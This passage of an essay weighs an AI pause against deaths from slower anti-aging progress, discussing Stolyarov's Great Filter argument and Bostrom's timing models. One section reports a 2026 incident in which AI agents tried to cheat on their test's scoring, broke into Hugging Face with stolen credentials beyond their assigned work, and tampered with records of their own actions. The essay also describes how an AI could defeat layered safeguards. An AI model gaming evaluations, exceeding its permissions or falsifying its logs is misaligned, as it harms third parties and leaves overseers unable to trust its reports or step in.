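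The discussion also raised a practical problem with exemptions. Many supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. A shortage would raise prices for people training robots and chatbots, and presumably for people training models to design drugs. A regulator could reserve chips for medicine, but would then have to check that the buyers were not using them for something more general.

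A pause would slow robotics less than chatbots, according to the same discussion, because robotics lacks data more than computing power. The same is probably true of aging research. If Miller is right that the field mainly lacks detailed records of human bodies over time, researchers could collect them during a pause.

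## Does the danger from AI outweigh the lives that speed might save?

The estimates of 3 million and 20 million deaths from a six-month pause cover only the harm from waiting. Supporters of a pause think advanced AI could kill everyone, and even a small cut in that risk would save many lives on average. Stolyarov explained in an essay about the war in Ukraine why he thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

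### The year of the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all life from becoming a civilization detectable across space. In *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, Stolyarov suggested that nuclear war might be that barrier. He thought humanity was in more danger than ever before and, if it survived the year, would never be in as much danger again, "at least not from manmade causes". Most of the ten reasons he gave concern Vladimir Putin, the pandemic and public attitudes to war.

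The fifth reason is that AI and nanotechnology "will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons". Stolyarov argues that they work in more sophisticated ways, so a catastrophe would involve a longer chain of events, giving people more chances to stop it. In his view, future AI will be safer because it will be "smart", while nuclear weapons are "dumb", hugely destructive and the most dangerous technology there will ever be. He also expects later inventions to protect people from asteroids, supervolcanoes and the side effects of other inventions, so that existential risk falls with every peaceful year.

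His timetable soon slipped. In *What Needs to Happen to Save Civilization by 2025*, Stolyarov (2023) told a conference that humanity was still in the Great Filter but might get out by March 2025 if scientists found a universal vaccine or cure for COVID and a cure for long COVID, the war in Ukraine ended, and the United States eased tensions with Russia and China. His slides do not mention AI as a danger, though he gave the talk six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. They cite the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who had put the chance of imminent global nuclear war at about one in six. Stolyarov seems to have found Tegmark more convincing on nuclear weapons than on AI.

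He does not appear to have revised the claim about AI since, although his U.S. Transhumanist Party counts reducing existential risk among its core ideals and keeps returning to the subject. In early 2026, the party's online *Transhumanist Party Enlightenment Salon* discussed the benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) and the race between countries to build it, according to the episode notes. In March the party was still asking where humanity stood in the Great Filter, this time because of a war with Iran.

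### Would a smart system be easier to stop?

Stolyarov's argument has some force. If a catastrophe needs ten steps and people have an even chance of stopping it at each one, it would happen only about once in 1,000 attempts. In a debate described in Mindplex Magazine's *An extropian festival*, several other transhumanists used similar reasoning to argue for many layers of imperfect safeguards. They were arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks safety has to be close to perfect.

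The calculation is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Unlike a warhead, a capable AI system pursuing a goal might look for a way around its safeguards, and a trick that defeats one may defeat the rest. If all ten shared a single weakness, the chance of catastrophe could be closer to one in two than one in 1,000.

People have also stopped events that could have led to nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Stolyarov himself cites a more recent case, November 15, 2022, when a stray Ukrainian missile killed two people in a Polish village. He calls it the most existentially dangerous day in human history and credits the Biden administration with investigating before anyone escalated.

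An incident in July 2026 tested the claim about AI more directly. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems.

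The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned work. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, though only on a small scale.

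As Stolyarov would predict, people had plenty of chances to intervene. The message board started on July 8 and the attack on July 11, but nobody stopped the agents in those three days. The tampering is the more serious problem for his argument, because people need accurate records to know when to step in.

Still, the agents were trying to get a better score, which is far from trying to take over the world. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so better monitoring might have stopped the incident on the first day. The incident is good evidence that intelligence alone does not make a system safer, but it provides little evidence about the chance of extinction.

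### How much risk would a pause have to remove?

A pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than this:

*break-even cut in risk = lives lost to the pause ÷ number of people alive*

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a six-month pause leads to 3 million deaths, it must lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to break even, such as from 5% to 4.96%. If it leads to 20 million deaths, it must lower the risk by about 0.24 points. For a ten-year delay, the break-even reduction is 0.75 points using the earlier estimate of 61.5 million deaths, and 5 points using the upper bound of 410 million.

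This calculation assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, that a pause has no other effects, and that future generations do not count. It also gives every life equal weight, regardless of age. Counting years of life instead changes the result somewhat, because people who just miss a cure lose more than people who might never have had one. Suppose a cure has a 30% chance of arriving and would give people another 1,000 years, while without it they would live another 40. Someone who just misses the cure loses 1,000 years, while someone who dies in an extinction loses 328 on average. The break-even for the 3 million then rises from 0.04 to about 0.11 percentage points, if everyone alive today would live to see the cure if it arrived.

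Whether a pause could cut the risk that much depends on how large the initial risk is. New Space Economy (2026) reports estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the reverse of Stolyarov's ranking. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, a pause that led to 3 million deaths would have to remove only about 1/270 of it to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. If the risk were just 1 in 1,000, the pause would have to remove more than a third of it, and a pause that led to 20 million deaths would lose more lives than it saved, on average, even if it removed all the risk. These estimates are judgments, and nobody has a good way to check them.

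Even if AI is safer than nuclear weapons, as Stolyarov claims, its danger could still outweigh the lives that speed might save, because he thinks the nuclear danger is very high. If the chance of nuclear war was one in six, and the risk of extinction from AI is a tenth of that, the AI risk is about 1.7%. A six-month pause would need to remove only about 2% of that risk to save 3 million lives.

A pause could also prolong other dangers that AI might reduce. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the risk of nuclear war is a reason to develop AI faster. Stolyarov's essay contains the premises of this argument, but he does not make it. On Ord's figures, an extra six months of nuclear risk adds only about 0.0005 percentage points, far less than 0.04. To matter as much as the delayed cure, the nuclear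 risk would have to be about 70 times higher, and AI would have to remove it promptly.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait for a safer launch. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and thinks critics who compare it to Russian roulette forget that everyone is already dying.

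His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold is surprisingly insensitive to doubts about the medicine. If superintelligence had only a 30% chance of delivering those 1,400 years, the limit would still be 91%. It falls to 33% if the gain is just 20 years. But the model also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40, and Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them.

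The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so in his other models people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. In the model 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait kills about 2% of people who would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait removes 5 points of risk and the loss is only a little over 1%, so the best wait is more than nine years.

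*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
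| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the justified wait, while expecting a much better life afterward shortens it. Giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor also shortens it, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

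Bostrom bases his main advice on a model that separates the years before AGI exists from any pause after it is ready to deploy. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is ready, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them, and to slow down again after a year or so. A month's pause would therefore achieve more then than it would today. He concludes that the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause could be short if safety tests go well and longer if they go badly.

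This fits what some AI companies seem to want. After the Hugging Face attack, people in the industry signed a letter about slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories do not want a pause now but would like the option later. The plan is weak because a company would have to stop just when its system had become most valuable, with competitors close behind. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, and without it there is less reason to save the pause for later.

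The models also overestimate how many people would die during a short wait. They assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years, but the world's actual death rate is about 0.76% because most people are not yet old. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, waiting becomes worthwhile in Bostrom's model when the initial risk is about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold drops to about 6%. A brief pause is therefore easier to justify than his table suggests, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

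Progress against aging would strengthen the case for waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. So if the research that Stolyarov campaigns for succeeds without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a delay to make AI safer.

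Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy, partly because a pause could go wrong in many ways. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or drive AI development into military programs and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

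### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered everyone who might ever live. Delay is also bad on that view, because with each century humanity puts off settling space, vast numbers of people never get to exist. But extinction would prevent all future people from existing. He calculated that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

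The effect is large even without space travel. If humanity lasted another 10,000 years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives. A pause that led to 3 million deaths would then need to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.0002 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.04. Bostrom had planned to analyze this perspective in the 2026 paper too, but left it for future work "which might never get done".

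Critics object to letting possible people outweigh actual ones. According to Mindplex Magazine, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a conversation with the writer Douglas Rushkoff that this way of thinking, in a sense, trivializes the suffering of people alive now. Another objection, closer to Stolyarov's own case against death, is that people who die lose the lives they have, while someone who is never born loses nothing. Yet Stolyarov ended his 2022 essay by warning that what humans do now will matter for "the future of the entire universe", so he evidently gives future generations some weight, though he does not say how much.

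The disagreement may not matter much for a six-month pause, because the break-even point is already low if only living people count. It matters far more for a delay of decades, which could lead to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people alive today for the sake of people who do not exist yet.

### Longevity advocates disagree

A person can want to cure aging without wanting to build AI as fast as possible. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists and wrote *The Abolition of Aging*, also wants radical life extension, but he takes the danger from AI much more seriously than Stolyarov does. In *Bletchley Park*, Wood (2023) called for a "much-needed global course correction" before AI passes beyond human understanding and control. He wrote this before the British government's AI safety summit that November and hoped the governments meeting there would act.

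Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and another prominent transhumanist, takes the opposite view. He has said that trying to ban or constrain AI at this point would be "counterproductive and ridiculous". Stolyarov's party quoted him in its announcement of a discussion of AI governance with Didier Coeurnelle, vice-president of the French Transhumanist Association, held days after the summit. Wood spoke at another of the party's events less than three months later, so its members have heard from both sides.

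Wood and Stolyarov agree that death from aging is terrible, but they differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone. When Stolyarov believes a risk of extinction is high, he favors caution. For example, he wanted both sides in Ukraine to negotiate and make concessions, and urged his readers not to throw away humanity's future "over a local conflict".
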